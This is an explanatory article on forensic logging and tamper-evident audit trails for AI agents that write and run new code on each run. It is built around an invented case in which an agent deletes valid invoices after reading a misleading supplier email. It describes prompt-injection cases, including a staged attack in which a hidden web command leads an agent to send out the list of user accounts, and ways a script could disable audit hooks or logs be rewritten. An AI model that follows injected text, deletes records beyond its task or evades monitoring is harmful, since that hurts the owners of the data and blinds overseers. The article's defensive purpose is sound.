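# Incident forensics and audit trails for AI agents that write new code on every run

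## Why code written afresh on each run is hard to investigate

Incident forensics is the work of finding out how and why a computer system did harm. Investigators rely on an audit trail, which is all the records that people and programs kept while the system was running and that can later be used to reconstruct events. The best single piece of evidence has usually been the program itself, because the code that did the damage was still on a disk afterward.

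An AI agent is a language model in a loop that lets it call tools, run code and read the results. Many agents write a new program for each task, run it immediately and then discard it. If such a program does harm, investigators may have nothing left to inspect, and asking the model to write the program again usually produces a different one.

### From an instruction to running code

Engineers can give an agent a fixed set of functions to call, or they can let it write programs. The second approach goes back at least to *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024), which proposed that an agent should run Python code for every action it takes in its environment, and that the output or error message should go back to the model as its next input.

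A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from first input to last action. The ordinary software that drives a run is usually called the harness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) defines the harness as all the code that executes between one call to the model and the next, and points out that audit evidence is created or lost there.

The harness first assembles the model's input, one long text that may contain the user's instruction, standing rules, descriptions of the available tools, notes from earlier runs and documents fetched for the task. If the model's reply contains a program, the harness runs it in a sandbox, a temporary computer isolated from the rest of the system. The harness then adds whatever the program prints, including error messages, to the input for the next call and repeats the process.

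In an example from OpenAI's instructions for its hosted sandboxes, an agent receives a file containing the numbers 10, 20 and 30, runs Python to add them, writes the total of 60 to a results file and reads the file back to check it. Runs are often less simple than this. According to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, the guide to a tool that lets models write and run Python, a model whose code fails can keep rewriting and rerunning it until it works. A single run can therefore produce several programs, and an early one may have changed something before it crashed.

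*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the agent's loop as a chain in which the current state leads to a model output, the output to an action, the action to an observation, and the observation to a new state. The observation depends on the outside world as well as on the action. The same program, run on two different nights, can get different answers from the same database, and this can change the rest of the run.

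### The invoices of night 41

In an invented example, a company runs an agent every night with the instruction to remove duplicate invoices from its accounts database. The agent uses a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers. Each night the harness starts a clean sandbox with a connection to the database. The agent reads recent correspondence with suppliers, writes a new Python script and runs it. The harness then destroys the sandbox.

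Nothing goes wrong for forty nights. On night 41, the script deletes 4,312 valid invoices. In that run, the agent had read a supplier's email that wrongly said invoices marked "pending" are duplicates. At this company, "pending" means not yet paid.

The script ended without an error, so the harness logged a successful run. By the time the accountants notice the gap in the morning, the sandbox no longer exists. The supplier's email may well have caused the bad rule, but the model could have arrived at the same rule without it, because the instruction never defined "duplicate".

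### Sampling, temperature and seed

To see why the case stays open even with the email in hand, one has to look at how the model produces a script. It does so one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as softmax then turns the scores *z* into probabilities *p*:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

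*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how spread out the probabilities are. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the next token in the script must name the column used to recognise duplicates. The candidates are `number`, `amount` and `status`, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | `number` | `amount` | `status` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
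| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and a high one gives less likely tokens more of a chance. Sampling means choosing the next token at random according to these probabilities. The software divides the range from 0 to 1 among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities, then draws a random number in that range. At temperature 1, `number` covers 0 to 0.665, `amount` covers 0.665 to 0.910, and `status` covers the rest. A draw of 0.30 gives `number`. A draw of 0.95 gives `status`, and the script will probably go on to delete invoices based on their status.

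Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next step, so one different token can change everything after it. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of an agent that writes a database query. In one run it selects records whose status is "active", and in another it selects those whose status is "active" or "pending". The queries differ by only a word or two but return different records.

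The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose sequence of numbers is determined by its starting value, the seed. Sampling gives the same text every time if the seed, model, input, settings and arithmetic are the same. Hydari and Iqbal demonstrate this with two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small older model, which generate identical tokens from the same seed. The sampling can therefore be repeated in principle, provided that someone kept the seed and a record of the other conditions.

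Customers of hosted models are rarely in that position. Anthropic rejects requests to Claude Opus 5 that change the temperature from its default, and it advises customers to omit the setting for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI offered a seed setting but promised only a best effort at repeatable output. A user on OpenAI's forum reports, in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, that one of the company's interfaces now marks the setting as deprecated and that another lacks it. Even without sampling, a hosted model can give different answers to the same request because of how its servers carry out the arithmetic. The invoice company therefore has no seed for night 41 and cannot request the same random draws again.

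The result depends on the input as well as chance, since everything in the input can affect the scores. Suppose that the supplier's email raises the score of `status` from 0 to 2. At temperature 1, its probability rises from 0.090 to 0.422, and its stretch of the line now begins at 0.578. With a draw of 0.70, the script gets `amount` without the email and `status` with it, so the email changes the result. With a draw of 0.95, the script gets `status` either way. An investigator who has only the finished script cannot tell whether the email changed the result.

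### The same incident with a stored program

If the company had used a conventional script, the investigation would be routine. A version control system keeps every past version of the script, along with who changed it and when. The investigator fetches the version that ran on night 41, restores a database backup from the evening before, runs the script on that copy and sees 4,312 invoices disappear. The investigator then steps through the program to find the faulty line and looks up who wrote it. To repair the script, a programmer corrects the line and adds a test to keep the fault from returning.

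Much of this carries over to AI applications whose own code fixes the order of events and calls a model only at certain points. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) examines an incident in one such application, GPT-Researcher, which writes research summaries and had drawn on a poisoned document. The run's log narrowed the cause to the retrieval of stored documents but did not show which function call had let the bad text in. Cai and colleagues analyzed the source code and found 1,895 calls that could have done so, and evidence from the log reduced the number only to 1,518. They then built a tool, Origin, to identify the responsible call, and it did so correctly in all eight attacks they tested against five applications.

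Origin reports the name of a call, a file and a line number, which is useful only if the file still exists and has not changed since the night of the attack. Cai and colleagues therefore restrict the method to applications with a fixed workflow. They leave for future research any agent whose model decides at run time what to do next. The invoice agent is even further outside the method's scope, because its model also writes the functions.

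The difference from conventional programs is easy to exaggerate, because they also depend on live data and timing, and some of their faults can't be reproduced on demand. A generated script, once saved, is ordinary Python, and if it runs again on the same data, it will normally delete the same 4,312 invoices. The randomness is in how the model writes the script, so saving it preserves the code but not the reason the model wrote it that way. Correcting the saved script also wouldn't fix later runs, because the model will write another one on night 42.

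### What goes missing

Three things can vanish after a run: the code, the exact input that the model received, and the state of the sandbox.

The code is the easiest to keep, because it passes through the harness as text or comes back to the customer in the provider's response. But a log can still miss it. *Code execution tool*, Anthropic's guide to its sandbox, describes the model writing a Python file with one tool and running it with another. A log that holds only the commands will show the name of the file that ran but not its contents.

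The exact input is harder to establish, since in many systems it exists as a whole only at the moment of the call. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, a forensic study of the personal assistant OpenClaw, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) found that the program does not permanently store the input it assembles for the model, and that its memory and configuration may have changed by the time anyone examines them. In long runs, the harness may also have replaced earlier exchanges with a summary, as Shah and Kathrotia describe. For night 41, the investigator therefore needs to know whether the model received the full text of the supplier's email or only an excerpt, and what text surrounded it, which the copy in the mailbox cannot show.

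The sandbox holds what the script used, such as exported tables, half-finished files and particular versions of software packages. How long it lasts depends on the service. OpenAI's Code Interpreter permanently discards a sandbox's data after 20 minutes without use, and the company advises customers to store whatever they need on their own systems. Its hosted sandboxes for agents expire after an hour without activity or automatic keep-alive signals, although copies of files in a designated output folder survive. Anthropic keeps a sandbox for up to 30 days, but starts a new one for each request unless the customer supplies the old one's identifier. It returns only the files that the program left in an output directory, and a script that deletes invoices and reports "done" may not write any there.

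### The investigator's questions

"What happened?" is really several questions, and they call for different evidence.

1. What ran? This asks for the text of the script that deleted the invoices, together with any earlier attempts in the same run.
2. What did it change? The database can answer this better than the script can, because a program may fail halfway or touch more than its text suggests. Shah and Kathrotia add a further point, whether the recovery afterwards really restored a safe state.
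3. What led the model to write it? Candidates are the company's vague instruction, the supplier's email, a note from an earlier night and the luck of the draw.
4. Which model wrote it? The name in the configuration file may not settle the matter. Anthropic, for one, offers an option that automatically reruns certain refused requests on a different model.
5. On whose authority did it act? Somebody gave the agent's database account the right to delete invoices, and somebody gave the instruction. The supplier had no say over the company's records at all.

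An answer to one of these questions can be mistaken for an answer to another. If the script contains a rule that deletes everything marked "pending", investigators know what ran. The matching wording makes the email a more likely cause, but the word "pending" was also in the database the model read. Even if the email were certainly the cause, the question of authority would still be open, because the company chose to let an agent read messages from outsiders and delete records in the same run, with nobody checking in between.

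## What to record on each run and where to capture it

The company can answer those questions about night 41 only from records it arranged to keep beforehand. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's engineers ran into this problem with a research agent. Users complained that the agent missed information that was easy to find. The engineers could not tell whether it had written poor search queries, picked poor sources or run into failing tools. They located the failures after adding tracing, a step-by-step record of each run, to the live system.

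### The minimum record

For an agent that writes and runs its own code, a workable minimum has twelve fields.

| Field | Entry for the invoice agent | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full model input | The complete text of every request, with the supplier's email as the harness inserted it | What led the model to write it? |
| Raw model output | Each reply before the harness trims or parses it | What led the model to write it? |
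| Model identifier | The name the harness requested and the name the provider returned | Which model wrote it? |
| Sampling settings and seed | Temperature and similar settings, and the seed if there is one | What led the model to write it? |
| Tool definitions and results | The tool descriptions in the input, the arguments of each call and whatever came back | What led the model to write it? |
| Code executed | The exact bytes of every script, including failed attempts | What ran? |
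| Interpreter and package versions | The version of Python and of each installed library | What ran? |
| Container hash | A fingerprint of the software image from which the sandbox started | What ran? |
| Data before and after | The old values of every row that the script changed or deleted | What did it change? |
| Exit status | The number the script returned on ending, with any error output | What ran, and did it finish? |
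| Network connections | Addresses, times and amounts of data | What did it change, and did it download more code? |
| Credentials and permissions | The database account's name and its rights at that moment | On whose authority did it act? |

Each entry also needs a timestamp and an ID that links it to its run and to the previous step. Without them, an investigator with thirty model calls and five scripts must guess which call produced which script.

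The recorded input has to be the exact request the harness sent, because a template and a list of documents are not enough. Tool definitions belong in the record because the model reads them too. *PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026), which describes a defense that checks each tool call before it runs, lists tool descriptions, web pages, stored memory and reusable instructions among the places where an attacker can plant text to steer an agent.

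The record should include both names for the model because they may differ. If the provider doesn't accept a seed, the harness should record that so nobody later assumes the seed was lost.

Investigators need the exact bytes of the code file, because a changed indent or an invisible character can alter what Python does. The harness should also store the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from those bytes. Changing any bit of the file changes the hash, so investigators can check that the file they hold is the file that ran.

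The script's results also depend on the software around it. If a new version of a library treats blank cells differently, the same script can match different invoices. A sandbox starts from a container image, which is a packaged copy of files and libraries identified by a hash. The company has to keep the image as well as the hash, because the image can't be recreated from the hash, though one copy may serve for months.

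An exit status of zero, the conventional sign of success, means only that Python reached the end of the script without an error, so it is easy to overrate. Permissions are easy to forget. An administrator who hears about the missing invoices may well cut the agent's rights within the hour, and the live settings will then no longer show what the agent was allowed to do.

The best time to record most of this is just before a tool runs. Li and colleagues observe that the exact arguments, the user's request and a list of what the agent has already read are all available then, and the harness can still stop the call. Their software freezes the arguments under an attempt number, records where each one came from, and adds the outcome afterward as a new entry. It also keeps entries for calls it blocked and calls whose outcome is uncertain. If a sandbox crashes halfway through a deletion, such an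 entry may be the only sign that the script started.

### Why the transcript may not contain the code that ran

The harness's transcript of a run contains the model's inputs and outputs, the tool calls, and their results. It usually includes the script as the model wrote it, which can differ from the code the computer ran.

The most common reason a transcript lacks the final code is that the agent edited a file after writing it. Suppose the agent writes a script that deletes invoices marked "void", tests it, and then runs a one-line command that replaces "void" with "pending" throughout the script. The transcript contains the original script and the command, but not the finished script. An investigator can reconstruct it by applying the edit, provided no other program changed the file in between.

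A program can also write code while it is running. Python's `exec` function runs a string as code, a technique called nested evaluation. If a script assembled that string from a rule in a supplier's email, the transcript would contain the instructions for assembling the code but not the code itself.

Even an ordinary import line in the transcript may not show which file Python loaded. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), the design document for Python's auditing features, mentions developers who name their own script `random.py` and then try to import Python's standard `random` library from it. Python may find their script first, but the transcript shows `import random` either way.

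The record also needs to cover child processes, which are programs that another program starts. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single shell command can escape the logging built into agent frameworks. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing agents' processes and files, adds that scripts created during the run and background child processes can escape it too. A background process can still be deleting rows after the harness has logged the result of the tool call.

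Finally, a script may download and run another script. The model did not write the second script and may never have read it, and the web address may serve something else by the time an investigator visits it.

### The four capture points

A company can capture records in the harness, at a gateway, in the interpreter or in the operating system. A gateway is a server that passes requests from many applications to model providers. The interpreter is the program that reads and runs a script.

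| Capture point | What it can record | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Inputs, outputs, tool calls, the user's request | What a script does once it has started |
| Gateway | All model traffic routed through it, including the name of the model that answered | Local tools, document retrieval, calls that bypass it |
| Interpreter | Source code as the interpreter receives it, including nested code | Programs in other languages |
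| Operating system | Processes, files and connections, whatever the language | The reason for an action, and what happens on other machines |

The harness is the natural place to start because so much of the minimum record passes through it. But it records running a script as a single tool call. Li and colleagues designed *PACE* on the assumption that a defender can't see what happens inside a tool, and the invoice agent's invoices disappear inside one.

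A gateway saves each team from building its own recorder. Boyu Wang explains in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), a post for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, that a gateway can record the model requested, the model served, the routing and the number of tokens, but not planning or tool work inside the application, which needs separate instrumentation. This account is probably reliable, because TrueFoundry is acknowledging the limits of its own product. A gateway also normally runs on a different machine from the generated code, which makes its log harder for a rogue script to reach.

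Neither of these points captures the final text of code that a script builds as it runs. The company needs a recorder in the interpreter to get that text.

### How PowerShell records script blocks

PowerShell, Microsoft's command language for administering computers, has had this kind of recorder for more than a decade because attackers also liked using it. Microsoft's *PowerShell ♥ the Blue Team* (2015) assumes that an intruder is already inside the network and lists what the defenders will want to know, including whether any code was created during the attack and what that code was.

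An administrator turns on script block logging through Group Policy (the central settings for a company's Windows machines) or in the registry of a single machine. A script block is a unit of PowerShell code, such as a function or an entire script. Once logging is on, every new session records the content of all the script blocks it processes, according to Microsoft's *about logging*. Each record goes into the Windows event log with event ID 4104.

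If a script unscrambles or assembles more code and runs it, the new code passes through the same engine, which logs it too. *PowerShell Obfuscation Detection Using Science* confirms that the log includes code generated or transformed at run time. Investigators need this for nested evaluation because the log then contains the assembled code as well as the instructions for assembling it.

PowerShell splits a long script across several log events, and the investigator has to put them back in order. Mandiant (2015), a security firm, reproduces an event headed "1 of 43" from a password-stealing script. Newer versions of PowerShell also write to a different log from the one that Windows PowerShell 5.1 uses. TrustedSec's *Building a Detection Foundation* warns that anyone who collects only one of these logs will miss some of an attacker's activity when the attacker switches between versions.

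Script block logging preserves code but records little about its effects. PowerShell can separately save a transcript of each session, with the commands and their output. Microsoft notes that the transcript's header has separate fields for the user who connected and the account that ran the commands. The two can differ, which matters when determining whose authority the commands ran under.

### How Python audit hooks work

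The invoice agent writes Python, which has had a comparable mechanism since version 3.8. Dower proposed it because monitoring from outside left two gaps. A system monitor might report that a program had started listening on port 5678, but not what the program had done before that. And a company might watch for `curl`, a common download tool, but miss downloads made with Python's own download function.

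An audit hook is a function that Python calls when it raises an event, which consists of a name and some details. The company registers the hook before the agent's script begins. Python raises events at fixed places inside the interpreter and its standard library, and passes each event to every hook in turn. A hook can log the event or raise an error to stop the operation.

Several events matter for generated code. A `compile` event occurs when Python translates source code into its internal form, and the event's details can include the source text. An `exec` event occurs when a program explicitly runs code that Python has already translated. Other events occur when a program loads a library, opens a file or uses a network address. If the script on night 41 built a deletion rule from the supplier's email and ran it through `exec`, the `compile` event could contain the finished rule, including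 the word "pending".

Python calls a second hook when it opens a file to run as code, and that hook can check or copy the file's contents. Code that a program passes straight to `exec` never goes through this hook, so Dower concludes that tracing all executed source requires both hooks.

A hook added from Python code applies only to the current interpreter, while one added in C, the language the standard version of Python is written in, applies to every interpreter in the process and can be in place before Python has finished starting. Python has no function for removing or replacing a hook. But the generated code runs in the same process, so a hostile script might damage the hook using the `ctypes` library, which lets Python programs read and write memory directly. Python raises events when a program uses `ctypes`, and these are worth sending to another machine immediately.

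Dower states that Python's audit hooks are not a sandbox, and notes that every past attempt to build one inside Python had failed. *Auditing Hooks and Security Transparency for Python* (Dower and Heimes, 2019) calls them "one piece of a complete security solution". The events listed in Python's *Audit events table* are those of CPython, the standard implementation, and other implementations may raise different ones.

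Benchmarks with no hook attached ran between 1.05 times faster and 1.05 times slower than before, which is no real difference. Dower did not report the slowdown with a hook attached, reasoning that anyone who adds one has chosen to accept it. A company should measure that slowdown on its own scripts, especially because ordinary library imports raise `compile` events too.

A more awkward gap for the invoice company is that `compile` events can miss the SQL command that deletes invoices. Python sends this command to the database over the network as text and never compiles it. If the script builds the command from fragments, no `compile` event will contain the result, so the database has to log it.

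### Following processes through the kernel

When a script starts other programs, the operating system is the one place where their activity comes together. The kernel is its core, through which every program must go to open a file, start a process or use the network. eBPF is a technology for loading small programs into a running kernel, which first checks that they will finish and won't corrupt memory. AgentSight, the tool that Zheng and colleagues built, uses it to watch an agent without changing the agent's code:

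1. AgentSight attaches probes to the functions SSL_read and SSL_write, which programs call to receive and send encrypted traffic. The text is still readable at those points, so the tool can copy the model's inputs and replies.
2. It records each new process and builds a family tree. In the tree, the harness might start Python, Python might start a shell, and the shell might start `curl`.
3. A filter in the kernel discards events from processes outside the tree. For the rest, AgentSight records requests to open files, make connections and launch programs.
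4. It links each model reply to later events. It uses the family tree, a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply, and matches between the reply's text and the details of an event, such as a file name or web address.
5. A second language model reads the linked events and writes an assessment with a confidence score.

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on a coding agent told to download and build a program. The program's instructions sent the agent to a web page with a hidden command, and the agent read the computer's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the steps from the web page to the transmission and condensed 521 events to 37. The second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. This was one staged attack, and the paper doesn't report a false alarm rate on harmless runs.

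With AgentSight running, Anthropic's Claude Code took an average of 2.9% longer across three tasks: 3.4% for studying a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling a project. Each task's figure comes from three runs with AgentSight and three without.

Zheng and colleagues go too far when they write that their signals establish cause definitively. A web address that appears first in a reply and then in a connection is good evidence that the reply caused the connection. Timing is weaker evidence, because a script from an earlier reply may still be running and may open a file within the same half-second.

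Operating systems reuse process numbers, so filing records only by number can attach one program's history to another. Where the kernel allows it, *Agent-Warden* ties its records to the kernel's own entry for the process instead.

On night 41, AgentSight would have recorded the model's reply with the script in it, the launch of Python and a connection to the database. It would not have recorded which invoices disappeared, because that happened on the database server. Kernel tracing also can't replace a copy of the code, because a request to open a file doesn't include the file's contents. If the sandbox runs on a provider's machines, the customer generally can't load anything into the kernel.

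This company would probably get the most for its effort from a good harness record, a Python hook and the database's own log. Kernel tracing becomes worthwhile once an agent can run shell commands or install software.

### How much existing logging methods cover

Few published methods combine capture inside the agent with capture outside it. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and compared the 16 logging approaches among them by ten criteria:

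- Where the log applies: to the run as a whole, to single calls to models and tools, or to communication between agents or components.
- What it contains: the context of the agents involved, inputs and results, measurements such as time and token use, reasoning, and permissions.
- How it collects the information: through instruments built into the agent's software, or by interception at an outside boundary.

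Approaches commonly record inputs, outputs and measurements. They record reasoning and permissions less often, and the survey's text mentions only five approaches that record either. Two keep reasoning that the agent wrote out, and three keep information connected with permissions. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the effort involved. A logger can capture a tool call as it happens, but somebody has to deliberately attach the permission behind it.

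Most of the approaches build logging into the agent's own software. Intercepting activity from outside that software captures events that such logging misses, but the records lack context, so investigators must work out which agent and task each event belongs to. The survey names only two approaches that combine both methods.

These counts describe research prototypes better than commercial practice, because the survey left out industrial documentation that lacked technical detail. None of its ten criteria covers the exact bytes of executed code, the versions of installed software or the state of the data before and after a run, so an approach could meet all ten and still leave the company unable to say what ran on night 41.

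### What OpenTelemetry's conventions cover

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the records programs produce about their own operation. Its conventions for generative AI standardize field names so that tools from different vendors can read one another's records.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers much of the minimum record. A span is the record of one operation, such as a model call. The conventions have fields for the model requested, the model used, the temperature, the seed, the reason the model stopped and the number of tokens. They also define a span for running a tool, with fields for its arguments and result.

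The most useful fields for an investigation are off by default. OpenTelemetry advises software makers not to record instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because they are often large and sensitive. Tool arguments and results are optional too. The invoice agent's script may well be passed as a tool argument. A default trace of night 41 would then show that a Python tool ran without raising an error, but it would not include the script or the email.

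OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has fields for the agent's version and the documents it retrieved, but none for the bytes that the interpreter executed, the container's hash or the agent's permissions. A company can add its own fields, though other vendors' tools won't be able to interpret them.

The conventions are also still changing. Boyu Wang reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and by August 21 it had made no official release there. The current version includes operations for planning and memory and is still labeled "Development". A company should therefore store the version number with its records, or an investigator may later misread a renamed field.

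### What full capture costs

Text is cheap to keep. Suppose that the invoice agent makes 30 model calls in a night, with an average input of 60,000 tokens. A token takes up about 4 bytes as ordinary English text, so the inputs come to:

30 × 60,000 × 4 bytes = 7,200,000 bytes, or 7.2 MB

That is about 2.6 GB a year. Most of it is repetition, because the harness sends the earlier messages again with every call. If the input grows steadily to 120,000 tokens by the last call, the average is about 60,000, but only 120,000 tokens are distinct:

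120,000 × 4 bytes = 480,000 bytes, or about 0.5 MB

To get this saving, the harness stores each message once under its hash. For each call, it stores the hashes of the messages in order, which adds perhaps a few tens of kilobytes over the night. An investigator can rebuild any of the 30 inputs from its list of hashes. If the harness replaces old messages with a summary partway through, it has to keep both the messages and the summary. It should also store a hash of each complete request so that the investigator can check the rebuilt version against it.

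If an invoice takes 1,000 bytes, the 4,312 deleted invoices take 4.3 MB, about nine times as much as the compact transcript. If the whole table has 200,000 invoices, copying it before and after each run would take 400 MB a night, or 146 GB a year. That is a good reason to save only the rows that change.

### Privacy, secrets and deletion

The stronger objection to full capture is that the records contain sensitive information. The invoice agent reads letters from suppliers, which include names, bank details and sometimes complaints about late payment. A complete log copies all of this to a second place, where other people may have access to it.

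Microsoft warns that script block logging can write passwords and other credentials from a script into the event log, and that an intruder who reads the log can use them to extend the attack. The harness should therefore record which account the agent used and what rights it had, but not the password. Secrets are harder to remove from the recorded code, because a model may paste an access key into the middle of a script.

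Filtering the records reduces the risk but can destroy evidence. OpenTelemetry lets software filter or shorten the messages it records. If the company's filter cuts each email to its first 200 characters, the sentence about "pending" invoices may be lost. A filter that replaces each secret with a fixed label does less harm, since an investigator can still trace where "key 7" went.

Encryption avoids some of this conflict. Protected Event Logging in Windows encrypts log entries with a public key, and the private key needed to decrypt them stays on another machine. An intruder who takes over the logging computer can't read the protected entries, but investigators can still open them elsewhere.

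For production systems that handle sensitive or bulky data, OpenTelemetry similarly recommends storing the content separately, with its own access rules, and putting only a reference in the trace. It has not yet standardized the format of those references, so each company has to make sure its own links keep working. Tracing systems often save money by keeping only some of their traces, but OpenTelemetry advises uploading the content even when the trace is dropped. This is essential for forensics because nobody knows in advance which run will need investigating.

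Providers delete sandboxes on their own schedules, so the harness has to copy out the scripts and other files before a run ends.

The company must also decide when to delete its own copies. Besides meeting any legal retention period, it should keep the records for longer than it takes to notice harm. Accountants spot 4,312 missing invoices within hours, but a dozen might go unnoticed until the end of the quarter, and a log deleted after 30 days would be gone by then.

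Logging everything is worth the risks for an agent that can delete records unsupervised, as long as access to the logs is tightly restricted. An agent that only reads public web pages needs less logging.

When the company has to delete the full text, it can keep the hashes and the basic facts of each run for longer. If the harness stored a separate hash of the supplier's email, an investigator could later get a copy from the supplier and check whether it is the message the agent read. This works only if the copy is identical to the last byte. The harness shouldn't store hashes of short secrets such as passwords, because anyone with the log could hash likely guesses until one matched.

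## Keeping the record safe from alteration

A hash stored next to a script is weak evidence that the script is unchanged if the same person can change both. An intruder, or an employee trying to avoid blame for an incident, could edit the script and replace the old hash with a new one. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable by tying each record to all the earlier ones.

### Chaining the records

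The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. For each new record, the logging software computes

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1) ‖ record *i*)

*H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and *h*(0) is a fixed starting value. Each hash depends on the one before it, so the latest hash, called the head, depends on every record in the log.

Suppose the harness logs three records on night 41. The hashes here are made up and shorter than real SHA-256 hashes, which are usually written as 64 characters.

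| *i* | Record | *h*(*i*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sent model input, including the supplier's email | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Ran script: delete invoices marked "pending" | 7be2 |
| 3 | Script ended with exit status 0 | c94d |

The employee changes "pending" to "void" in record 2. An auditor then recomputes the chain from the top. Record 1 still gives 3fa1, but 3fa1 joined to the altered record 2 gives 58d0. The log contains 7be2, so the check fails at record 2.

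The employee might also replace 7be2 with 58d0. Record 2 now passes, but record 3 fails, because 58d0 joined to record 3 hashes to e617 and the log contains c94d. If the employee also replaces c94d with e617, the whole chain is consistent again. The auditor can then catch the change only by comparing the new head, e617, with a copy of c94d that somebody saved elsewhere beforehand.

A company that must delete old personal data can do so without breaking the chain if the software chains a hash of each record's contents instead of the contents themselves. The record itself has to stay, since removing it would break every later link. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, clears the encrypted contents at the end of the retention period and keeps the rows, so the chain still verifies.

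### What a chain alone misses

If the employee removes record 3, the first two records still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening AI agents' work on DNA, points out that a log with its end cut off looks the same as a log that was always shorter. The remedy is to keep the head and the number of entries where the log's administrator can't change them.

Somebody with full control of the log can also delete it all and build a new chain. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which deals with robots controlled by language models, therefore signs the head at intervals or deposits it with a separate service, a step called anchoring. The interval determines how much history an attacker can rewrite unnoticed. If the invoice company anchors its log at six each morning and the script runs at two, an attacker has four hours to falsify the record of that run. Anchoring just before and after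 any script that can delete records shortens this window to roughly the script's running time.

Adding a secret key to the hash calculation stops people who can write to the log but don't have the key from altering entries undetected. But the logging machine needs the key, so an intruder who takes over the machine gets it too. Forward-secure logging limits the damage by replacing the key with its hash after each entry and erasing the old key. Nobody can reverse the hash, so an intruder can't use a stolen key to forge entries from before the theft.

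Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* combines changing keys with a single running authentication code for the entire log. The software overwrites that code with every entry, so an intruder can't recover the earlier code needed to make a shortened log pass verification. But no cryptographic method protects entries made after the intruder has taken over, and a company that kept the first secret key could regenerate all the later ones and rewrite the entire log.

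### Proving one record without the rest

Checking a hash chain is slow because an auditor who wants to verify a January record against December's latest hash has to work through every entry in between. A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs, which makes the check much shorter.

Certificate Transparency uses such trees for its public logs of the certificates by which websites prove their identity. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, the specification for its second version, define the hashes as follows:

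- for a record: *H*(0x00 ‖ record)
- for a pair: *H*(0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

The different first bytes keep anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record. In a log of four records, the software hashes each one to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It combines *a* and *b* into *g*, *c* and *d* into *h*, and *g* and *h* into the root, *k*. To prove that the fourth record is in the log, the company supplies *c* and *g*. The auditor hashes the record to get *d*, combines *c* and *d* to get *h*, then combines *g* and *h* and checks that the result is *k*. The auditor never sees the other three records, which is useful when they contain suppliers' bank details.

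The same structure can show that nobody has changed earlier records. If the log grows to seven records, the new root combines *k* with a hash *l* that covers records five to seven. An auditor who saved *k* needs only *l* and the new root to confirm that the first four records haven't changed.

These proofs grow with the logarithm of the log's size. If the invoice agent produces 200 records a night, the log holds 73,000 after a year. Proving that any one of them is in the log takes at most 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. Proving that a later version of the log extends an earlier one takes at most 18 hashes.

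The proofs are useful only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* describes a tree nearly the same as Certificate Transparency's, and assumes that the logger is untrustworthy and that auditors keep challenging it. If nobody outside the company ever saves a root, the company can replace the whole tree.

Even then, a company could keep two versions of its log and show one to an insurer and the other to a supplier. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conclude that clients have to treat each log as a trusted third party. One answer is to have several independent witnesses countersign every root, because the company would then need their signatures on both versions.

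### Signatures, timestamps and write-once storage

A digital signature is computed from data with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Signing the root of a log stops an outsider from substituting a forged log, but the key's owner can still sign a false record that no later check will detect. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) acknowledges this limitation in the system it describes.

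An outside timestamp prevents backdating. The company sends a hash of its log to a timestamping service, which adds the current time, signs the result and returns it. A company that rewrites its log in March can't get a timestamp from February. It could, however, prepare two versions on the night of the incident, get a timestamp for both and later produce the more flattering one.

Write-once storage blocks changes to a file, including deletion, until a set date, while hashes, signatures and timestamps only reveal damage. Crosby and Wallach note that the storage's security depends on the device working correctly, so the company still needs the hashes. The company should also find out who can lift this restriction on changing files.

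| Protection | Attack it stops or exposes | What still gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Editing, removing or reordering records in the middle | Cutting off the end, or recomputing the chain |
| Head and entry count kept elsewhere | Cutting off the end, or rewriting the log | Changes to entries made since the last deposit |
| Merkle tree with saved roots | Rewriting anything under a saved root | Different versions for different auditors |
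| Signature | A forged log from an outsider | Forgery by the key's owner |
| Outside timestamp | Backdating | Several versions made at the time |
| Write-once storage | Deletion and overwriting | Anyone who can lift the lock |

### A sealed trace for agents that work together

Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi (2026), in *A2A-ForensicTrace*, combine several of these protections for Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents run by different organizations find one another and exchange tasks. Their system works in four steps:

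1. A capture program turns selected messages and observations into records of fixed types, such as a request with its response.
2. The software works out links between the records, for example from a request to the ability that the other agent used to answer it.
3. It hashes every record and link and combines the hashes into a Merkle root.
4. It signs a receipt containing the root, a hash of the complete bundle and details of the incident.

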